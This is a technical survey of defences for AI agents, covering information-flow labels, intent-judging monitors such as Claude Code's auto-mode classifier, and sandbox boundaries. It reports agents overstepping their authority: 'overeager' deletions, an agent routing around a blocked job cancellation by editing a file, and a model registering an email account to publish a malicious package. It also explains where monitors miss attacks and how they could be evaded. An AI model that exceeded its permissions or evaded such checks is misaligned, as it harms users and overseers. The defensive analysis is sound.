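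A prompt injection in the chat can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never received the chat. The injection could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL needs labels as well as two models. However, the policy blocks the call even when the address is really Bob's.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. Their system can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from a network without prior approval, and it reports what the model needs to fix. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached that step.

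### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's original scores, which Zhao and colleagues reproduce, come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel settings. With OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, CaMeL completed 62.5% to 81.4% of the tasks, depending on the setting, and one of 949 attacks succeeded. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also now old, it completed about half the tasks in three settings but only 1.4% in travel.

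Newer models lose less under CaMeL, but the loss is still noticeable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a main agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL with no policies, so this loss came from the way it plans. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format.

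In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Without policies, CaMeL completed the task in 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it did so in 37.5% of runs with either model. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only five of 622 attacks had succeeded without them. On this small benchmark, writing the plan in advance provided most of the protection, and adding policies meant that CaMeL completed the task in far fewer runs.

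CaMeL also takes longer. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

### Where CaMeL loses track

Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a plan branches on a secret, CaMeL raises the labels of variables that change on the branch it takes. It doesn't relabel a variable that would have changed on the other branch, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, and some ways of combining text remove the "untrusted" label.

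Their fix is a small programming language in which every operation propagates labels, along with a harness that runs it. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the harness prevents these kinds of leak. The proof does not cover information that a program reveals by whether it finishes, and it assumes developers have labelled the data sources correctly.

Another gap appears when one CaMeL agent gives work to another, because the second agent treats the first agent's message as a request from its user. If that message includes text from a web page, the second agent treats the text as trusted even though no one has endorsed it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by splitting the message into instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and data, which keeps its labels.

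On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the repair. The repair lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show how much protection CaMeL adds to the strongest models. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5.

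### FIDES hides text until the agent needs it

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets an agent choose its actions one at a time instead of writing a complete plan. FIDES keeps a label for the model's context, which is all the text the model has read so far. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the context's label. If reading a part would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

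The model can then pass the variable to another tool unread, ask a quarantined model a question about it, or open it. Opening it gives the whole context the variable's label. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels on the decision to make the call and on the arguments. For example, a policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body.

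Suppose a user asks for a calendar entry if any of the latest three emails requests a meeting. Instead of reading the emails itself, the agent can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no. FIDES records the type of the answer in the label, and a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text, since one bit is unlikely to contain a prompt injection. In effect, the policy endorses the answer automatically. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because few of the tasks needed it.

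FIDES guarantees only that explicit flows obey the policy. According to Costa and colleagues, covering implicit flows too would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects once it had called a tool that may read secrets.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
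|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The checks therefore provide the guarantee, and the hidden variables recover some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. On travel tasks, the variables hurt because GPT-4o had trouble using them. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

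Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is. In practice, many agents ask a person before they do anything consequential, and the benchmark doesn't count those interruptions. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish with no human approval. An ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3%, the same agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies, so that the model can plan around them.

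This is a good argument for labels where the alternative is constant approval prompts. But the security comparison assumes that people would reject harmful calls when asked to approve them, and the researchers didn't test this with real users.

Kolluri and colleagues' rule for tools that send data would also have let the API key go to GitHub. The rule allows a call if the recipients may read the data or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. The developer had asked for the upload and no outsider's text was involved, so the second condition would hold even if the key were correctly labeled. A rule requiring both conditions would block the upload of a correctly labeled key.

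### LACUNA checks the code first

LACUNA's compiler checks whether an agent's Scala code is valid and what it can access before the code runs. The code can use a file, a connection or a tool only if the surrounding program has given it a value that grants access, which is close to what Hardy meant by a capability. The compiler also tracks where these values go, so the code can't keep a file connection and use it after its permission ends.

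Zhao and colleagues put secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can process the contents only through a function that holds no capabilities, so the function can't write to a file, open a connection or send the contents to an online model. The result stays in the wrapper. An online model could therefore write a program to analyse a confidential contract without reading the contract. A trusted model on the user's computer could read it inside the wrapper.

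On AgentDojo, seven of 949 attacks succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one with o4-mini. The compiler can't stop an attack that misuses access the task needs. LACUNA completed between 43% and 71% of the tasks, depending on the model and setting.

The drawback is clearer on a set of 392 customer-service tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Flash model solved 76.0% of them through LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as "on par", though LACUNA scored 14 points lower. In the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code this model wrote, and the model had to try again. The researchers suspect that models write Scala less well than Python partly because their training data contains less Scala.

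### A new policy for each tool call

Adam and colleagues propose a system that can also stop harmful combinations of tool calls. It changes what a tool may do based on what has already happened in the session, rather than labeling each piece of data.

A program analyses the tool's code and produces a synopsis, a short list of effects such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each effect, and the analysis confirms that every effect has one. Just before each call, the harness compares the synopsis with a policy for that call and sends the tool its sandbox settings. If an earlier call copied a file containing an API key, the policy for the upload can switch off the network or hide that file. Hiding the file lets the rest of the project go to GitHub without the key, although this presumably works only if Git hasn't already recorded a copy of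 the file.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. The first was the GitHub upload, the second involved a settings file in the wrong folder, and the third involved a tool that secretly reported on its own use.

| Protection | Correct decisions, of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| One fixed sandbox | 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 5 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 6 |

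The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about the hardest step, choosing the right policy for each call, because the researchers assumed an "oracle" that supplied it. In the GitHub scenario, the oracle already had the information that the fixed sandbox lacked, which was that the file contained a secret. The system also depends on tool developers to add the sandboxes, and it needs special hardware or a similar method to prove that a remote tool is running the code that the program analysed.

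### Label creep

In a conventional program, an analyst can often work out which inputs affect which outputs. But in a language model, any part of the context may affect any part of the answer, so the safe assumption is that the answer carries the labels of everything the model has read.

If Ana's agent reads her private settings, only Ana may receive anything it writes afterwards. If it then reads a web page, all its later decisions are untrusted. The agent can no longer post a message to her team or change an important file, even when these actions are unrelated to the settings or the web page. These labels stay until somebody declassifies or endorses the data, so they build up over a session. This is called label creep, and it explains why the ordinary agent in the FIDES test went from completing 93.3% of the Slack tasks to 20.0%.

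A quarantined model keeps untrusted text out of the main context, but its answers still carry labels. *SPA* (2026) tracks labels across a user's successive requests and gives each such answer the labels of all its inputs and of the conditions under which the step ran. Otherwise an attacker could use the quarantined model to get untrusted text treated as trusted.

Dividing work among several agents helps somewhat. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that carried a sensitive label. That share fell when they used more agents or gave all the sensitive tools to particular agents. It also fell when agents could contact each other directly, because a message that passes through a third agent labels that agent too.

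If every agent can contact every other, the number of links to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Even with the ideal arrangement for each task, sensitive labels still spread from one call to another, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents will need declassification as well. The simulation used no language models and counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular figure.

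### Removing labels safely

One approach is to estimate which inputs affected an action and drop the labels of the others. In a test with an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in that test. *Ghost in the Agent* similarly gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. Such estimates could make labels much more practical, but they replace a guarantee with a probability, and an attacker may look for cases where the estimate is wrong.

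Another approach lets people endorse data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks. If the user endorses the email once, Prudentia can carry out all ten without asking again, but if the agent reads it without endorsement, the user has to approve each action separately.

The plan can also endorse data. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that decides what to endorse before it reads anything untrusted. On the banking tasks, endorsement raised Randori's completion rate from 62.5% to 75.0% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 54.2% to 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5. With its policies enabled, CaMeL completed 37.5% of these tasks using MiMo-v2.5.

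Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Using labels to block such an attack would also block the genuine payment. Garby and colleagues also warn that nothing stops a careless model from endorsing too much.

Declassification is less advanced. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each call that would send such data. This is sensible, but the user must then notice any secret that nobody mentioned, as in the GitHub case.

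### Shell commands and structured tools

To label a tool's output, a monitor needs a list of what the tool may read. FIDES combines the labels of the call, its arguments and all stored data the tool may read, then applies the result to everything the tool may write. The lists of what a tool may read and write are short for a weather lookup tool, but for a shell they include nearly every file in the sandbox.

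An operator who follows the rule exactly has to give every command's output the strictest label. If the operator lists only the files named in the command, the monitor will miss any others that a script opens. FIDES assumes that the tools are trustworthy, which is hard to justify for a script the agent has just written. In the ActPlane test, FIDES missed nearly all the violations hidden in harmless-looking files.

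LACUNA has a similar limit, because the compiler can't track what an external program does after Scala code starts it. Scala's "safe mode" forbids starting external programs, and Zhao and colleagues say that without it an agent's code needs the same treatment as any other untrusted code. With safe mode on, a developer would have to provide a separate tool for running a project's tests, and the compiler would have to rely on that tool's description. The code analysis that Adam and colleagues use can't examine shell commands, databases or web services either, so their system relies on sandboxes around these.

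Kernel labels like ActPlane's can follow a script into the programs it starts, but when a program reads several files, they can't show which ones affected its output.

Structured tools make tracking much easier, because a policy can set different rules for each field of a call. But somebody has to write and describe a tool for every operation, and the agent can't combine programs in ways nobody planned for.

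Tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted text are difficult even with structured tools. Costa and colleagues found that about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions after seeing a tool's results, compared with 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Most debugging requires this too, because a coding agent runs a program, reads the error and decides what to try next. AgentDojo gives its agents fixed tools and no general shell, so its completion rates are probably a poor guide to how these systems would do on coding work.

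## Can a monitor judge an action against the user's intent?

A developer who approves an agent's commands by hand considers whether each one belongs to the job. Labels can't do this because they record where data came from, not why the agent is using it. Intent-level mediation tries to automate the developer's check by having a monitor compare each action with the user's task, as well as with fixed resource rules, to decide whether to allow it. People describe tasks in ordinary language, so the comparison nearly always involves a language model.

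The designs differ mainly in when they use that model. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, in which a model writes a policy for the task before the agent starts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model judges each action just before it happens (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) start from written safety rules, which a model turns into checks that a computer can run.

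| System | What the judge receives | What it doesn't receive | After a refusal | What makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The request, tool descriptions and context that a developer trusts | Emails, file contents and other tool results | The agent gets the reason and can try something else | Fixed code, using a policy that a model wrote |
| Auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The agent's explanations and the tools' results | The agent gets the reason; after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over | A model |
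| GuardAgent | Safety rules, the user's input and a log of the agent's reasoning and actions | No deliberate exclusions | The action doesn't go ahead, and GuardAgent gives its reasons | Code that a model writes for each case |
| ShieldAgent | Safety rules, the session so far, the current web page and the proposed action | No deliberate exclusions | The agent gets an explanation and a list of broken rules | A calculation based on facts that a model supplies |

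### Conseca writes the policy first

Suppose Alice asks an agent to read her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. Conseca's policy model receives her request, the users' names and addresses, and a list of folders. It doesn't receive the emails, since a stranger could have written one of them. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, the resulting policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has an address at her company and the subject contains "urgent". Each rule comes with a short reason that a person can check. Ordinary code then checks every command against the policy, so a prompt injection that the agent reads later can't change the rules.

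The subject-line rule is weak because the agent writes the subject itself. A hijacked agent could easily include the required word, and a legitimate reply without it would fail the check.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. On average, the agent finished 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It finished none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked this in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. The researchers tried only this attack and gave no rates of false approvals or refusals, so the test shows that the idea can work but not how often it does.

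Keeping untrusted text from the policy model also limits what the model can predict. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the policy model has to write rules for tasks it hasn't read.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that a hijacked agent has more context than the policy model, so it may be able to guess the policy and plan a series of permitted actions that together do harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca checks each action by itself, so it might allow one email after another until they flood somebody's inbox.

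The tests of Progent and ActPlane's safety tests later used the same division of labour.

### What auto mode judges

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model, called the classifier, to judge actions, but most actions never reach it. Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, the latter because a developer can review them through version control. The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage takes the same text and reasons about it before deciding.

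The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a Git project). That doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches from the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

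Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because prompt injections usually arrive in them. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. But without the tool results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

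Anthropic also tried adding the explanations and results, which made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. So in that test, the user's messages helped mainly by preventing false refusals.

### Where the 83% comes from

Anthropic says that auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviours, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. The figure comes from 52 real actions by Claude Code that Anthropic employees had either refused or flagged afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

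Anthropic measured false refusals by running the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of them. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, but it would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. Anthropic accepted more misses from the full classifier in exchange for far fewer interruptions. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full classifier missed 5.7%.

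In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) has not necessarily asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several newer tests, the largest with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so developers might do somewhat better at work, but the gap between the testers and auto mode is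 very large.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work they were doing may explain part of the gap.

Two outside companies tested auto mode with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research found attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never received, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of what the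 classifier adds. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation.

None of these results replaces the 83% figure, because each test used a different kind of action, and the newer post gives no new rate of false refusals. But many more people now depend on the classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

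### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's goal was clear but its exact scope wasn't. The requests asked the agent to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch, and similar items nearby belonged to other people. Another Claude model then judged each of the agent's 253 changes against that rule. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

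Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised changes, partly because the classifier never judges edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 changes. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could remove the same job by editing a file that listed the jobs. Of the 160 changes it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

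Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because they designed the requests to be hard, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The benchmark also kept its lists of jobs and services inside the project folder, which probably makes the gap for file edits look larger than it would in most projects. The test is from April 2026, before Anthropic's later changes. Still, it suggests that the classifier is much better at recognising a dangerous kind of command than at working out which items a vague request covers. The missed file edits are a failure of complete mediation, and a better classifier wouldn't fix them.

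### GuardAgent and ShieldAgent check written rules

GuardAgent is for operators who already have rules, such as a hospital that lets nurses use some databases and not others. A model reads the rules and the agent's log, makes a plan, and writes a short program using functions the operator supplies. GuardAgent runs the program and allows or blocks the action based on the result.

Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent with GPT-4, now a very old model, on 316 hospital requests and 200 web tasks. GuardAgent missed 2.5% of the forbidden hospital requests and 20% of the forbidden web tasks, with no false refusals. Its accuracy was 98.7% on the hospital requests and 90.0% on the web tasks, compared with 97.5% and 82.5% when GPT-4 judged the cases directly, without writing code.

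In one case, a nurse's request needed the diagnosis database, which nurses are not allowed to use. The direct judge added that database to the list of permitted ones and approved the request. GuardAgent's program compared the request with the real list and refused it. Code prevents this kind of error, but a model still writes the code and can misunderstand a rule. GuardAgent missed a rule about films and music more often than the other rules because that rule covered so many situations.

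ShieldAgent does more of the work in advance. A model extracts rules from documents such as laws and company handbooks, rewrites them in formal logic and groups them by the actions they concern. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent finds the relevant rules, and models decide whether each fact that the rules mention is true. A program then checks the rules. The final decision uses a weight for each rule, which ShieldAgent learns from examples:

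P(situation with the action) − P(situation without it) ≥ ε

P is higher when a situation satisfies more of the rules, especially those with large weights, and the operator chooses the threshold ε. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false refusals. But with weights, an action can break a rule and still pass.

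On the paper's benchmark of web tasks, ShieldAgent was right about 91% of the time and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe sessions. The paper also reports 90.1% recall, which is the share of broken rules that ShieldAgent identified, not the share of unsafe actions it stopped. When ShieldAgent worked alongside a live agent on GitLab, a site for sharing code, the share of successful tasks that followed the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, but nearly half still broke a policy.

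### Judging what a command does

All these judges have the same problem as the command lists described earlier: a command's text may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes old build files and recompiles a project. It deletes only those files in one project, but deletes the source code in another that has different build settings.

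The Caper system first runs each command in a container without network access and records the command's system calls. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and secrets the command read. A model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the container and gives the agent a reason for the rejection.

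To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, each with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper left harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. Without the report, the same model left harm in 17.6% and blocked 61.8% of the twins, because it had no way to tell the two apart. Auto mode left harm in 62.7%. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so that last figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships.

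When the researchers gave Caper's model the report and the command but not the user's request, harm fell further, to 1.0%, with no false refusals. These tasks therefore test whether a judge can detect the damage more than whether it understands the user. SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied harms, may be a better guide. Harm occurred in 6.7% of its tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and might, for instance, delay the harm until after the trial run.

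Zheng and colleagues' monitor, AgentSight, also connects an agent's purpose with its effects, but it only observes. It reads the decrypted messages between the agent and its model while recording kernel events. It links the two by tracing which process started which, looking for events within a fraction of a second of a model's response, and matching file names and web addresses that appear in both. A second model reads the combined record and explains anything suspicious.

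In one trial, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent that was building a program to send a system file to a stranger. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Even a correct alarm, though, would come after the file had been sent. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues report case studies but no error rates, so it isn't clear how often the second model would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

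### Can a model be a reference monitor?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model should not make the final decision about whether to allow an action. Engineers can check an ordinary reference monitor against a precise description of what it must allow and refuse. No such description exists for a model that judges intent, so nobody can prove that it will apply the policy consistently. Even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a small change in the input can still change the answer.

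An attacker can also look for such changes. The text that misleads the agent may also mislead its judge, and the paper cites work in which attacks developed separately against a model and its guard got past both when used together. This danger is greatest for GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, which read the agent's log or the web page. Conseca avoids most of it by withholding untrusted text. Auto mode avoids some of it, but untrusted text can still get through if a user pastes it into a message or the agent repeats it in a tool call.

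The reply is that fixed rules also produce errors. Deleting an email may be right when the user is clearing out junk and wrong when the user wants a summary, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every task. A rule that can't distinguish these two cases will always get one of them wrong. The paper accepts part of this, since it treats writing a policy that captures the user's intentions as an unsolved problem.

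Operators can also combine the two. Suppose F is the set of actions that the fixed rules permit and M is the set that the model approves. If the monitor allows only actions in both sets, then:

Allowed = F ∩ M ⊆ F

A misled model can then refuse useful work or fail to stop something within F, but it can't permit anything that the fixed rules forbid. This guarantee no longer holds if the model can also grant exceptions, for example by letting a command run outside the sandbox. Tsai and Bagdasarian similarly expect developers to keep hand-written rules or human approval for serious actions such as unlocking a door.

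The objection is therefore a good reason not to use a model as the only barrier, but a much weaker reason not to use one inside another barrier, because the realistic alternative there is often a person who approves nearly everything.

### What the user typed, wants and may do

Suppose Alice asks an agent to clean up the old branches in a project she shares with Bob. Her request could cover all of them, but she only wants to delete the ones she has finished with. She is authorised to delete her own branches but not Bob's. A monitor can read her request, but it has to guess what she wants, and it needs records to learn which branches she may delete.

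A monitor that judges intent is most useful when the request is broader than what the user wants, as with the API key that went to GitHub. Anthropic has since added rules about secrets to auto mode's classifier and given it information on whether an upload will be public. These changes might prevent a similar leak, but the classifier doesn't receive the results of file reads, so it may have no evidence that the file contains a key.

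Asking the user what they want may work better for a whole plan than for single commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, although they probably reject many of those for reasons unrelated to safety.

The idea fails when the user sincerely asks for the harmful act, as the employee did in the phishing exercise. Even a monitor that checked actions perfectly against instructions would have approved that request. It would presumably have refused if it had instead checked the request against what the employee wanted, but for that it would have needed information about where the prompt came from.

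An employee who is about to leave a company might knowingly ask an agent to send the company's customer list to a private account. The action is wrong because the company hasn't authorised it, but it matches the employee's intent, so a monitor that checks only for that match would allow it. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions leaves out such cases because it counts only harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

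Auto mode partly addresses this with "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. These include sending code or secrets to outside parties, and an organisation can add its own rules. A user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. That might give a deceived employee time to reconsider, but it wouldn't stop a determined one. The classifier also still has to recognise the action.

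When an organisation keeps clear records of who may do what, it can often enforce those permissions without judging intent. A hospital could have the agent query its databases through the nurse's account, and the diagnosis database would then reject the request regardless of any model's output.

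## When is a coarse boundary enough?

A monitor needs to interpret an action only if the action could do harm. Suppose an agent works on a copy of one public file, in a container with no network connection, and the operator deletes the container afterwards. The semantic gap remains, but it matters very little whether a given command was a sensible step, a mistake or an attacker's idea.

Anthropic distinguishes how likely an agent is to fail from the "blast radius", the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failure less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. A coarse boundary directly limits that damage.

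### Taking authority away

Most harms require two conditions at once. To leak a secret, an agent needs the secret and a way to send it out. To destroy something permanently, the agent needs permission to change it, and there must be no other copy. An operator can prevent the harm by removing either condition, whatever the agent's reasons.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox removes the first condition for one kind of leak. Willison describes a hosted sandbox from the software company Deno that does this. Programs inside get a placeholder instead of an API key. When they send a request to the approved site, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. As with OpenShell's model key, code in the sandbox can use the real key but can't copy it.

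An agent with open internet access may also obtain credentials of its own. Before Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, it found a free email provider and used an address from it to register an account. Withholding credentials therefore works best when the network is closed too.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen or misused credential works. Revoking Cowork's session token also leaves the user's own login intact. But short token lifetimes don't prevent fast mistakes such as the PocketOS deletion, which took about nine seconds.

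Disposable environments remove whatever an agent or attacker left behind. Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes a security company's system for patching undisclosed software flaws. The system runs each job in its own small virtual machine, which can contact only package registries, and destroys the machine at the first rule violation. Starting afresh helps less if the next session loads something from the last one. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection can survive in an agent's memory, instruction files or a shared folder.

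Denying network access by default is the simplest defence against leaks, because there is no list of destinations to get wrong. The operator then has to install in advance any software the task needs, or open a network route for it.

Making changes recoverable limits lasting damage but doesn't prevent leaks. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option protects against a mistaken delete command, but an agent could presumably still overwrite a file with nonsense, so a backup is safer.

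### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, depending partly on how well the typical user can judge what an agent is about to do.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Anyone who uses the chat service | Developers, who can usually read shell commands | Office workers, who usually can't |
| Where code runs | In a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | On the user's computer, in an operating-system sandbox | In a virtual machine on the user's computer |
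| What stays exposed | Files in the session, and Anthropic's servers if the container fails | The project folder, and other readable files if the user opens the network | The selected folder, and whatever the user's connectors can reach |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Exceptions depend on the user's judgement | The computer has to start a whole virtual machine |

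With claude.ai, the main danger is to Anthropic and its other customers, so most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and checking how internal services identify each other. The container covers only the code Claude runs, so when Claude uses a connector (a link to another service), the effects happen outside it.

Claude Code can't be so isolated, because a coding agent is of limited use without the developer's files and tools. At launch, it could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or access the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that lets it write inside the project folder without approval and blocks network access by default. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply these restrictions to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run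 a command without them.

Cowork's users may not know what a shell command does, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The virtual machine can reach only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. This protects the rest of the computer well but protects the selected folder less. In the upload case, files from that folder left through an approved domain.

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop (the part of the harness that calls the model and passes on its tool calls) also ran inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working, including the agent that might have helped the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and sites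 that code can reach.

That seems mostly right, since running code is the most dangerous thing an agent does. But in the first version, nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, which Anthropic had presented as an advantage over Claude Code. The loop now runs outside the boundary, where it reads untrusted text and acts on the model's output, so more depends on the loop being correct.

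Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, so it no longer limits what they do. These servers are programs on the user's computer that give an agent extra tools through a common standard. They had been hard to audit, and some needed to work with other local programs, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user might install, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

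### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. Measuring carelessness requires knowing how many of the approved requests users should have refused. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's later test, in which testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands.

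The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, which measures interruptions rather than harm. Suppose Claude Code would have shown 100 prompts without the sandbox, and users would have refused about seven. The sandbox removes about 84 of those prompts, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the seven refusals were among them. Users can still refuse any commands that are among the remaining 16, perhaps with more attention than before. Any that are among the 84 now run without a prompt, and safety depends entirely on what they can do inside the boundary.

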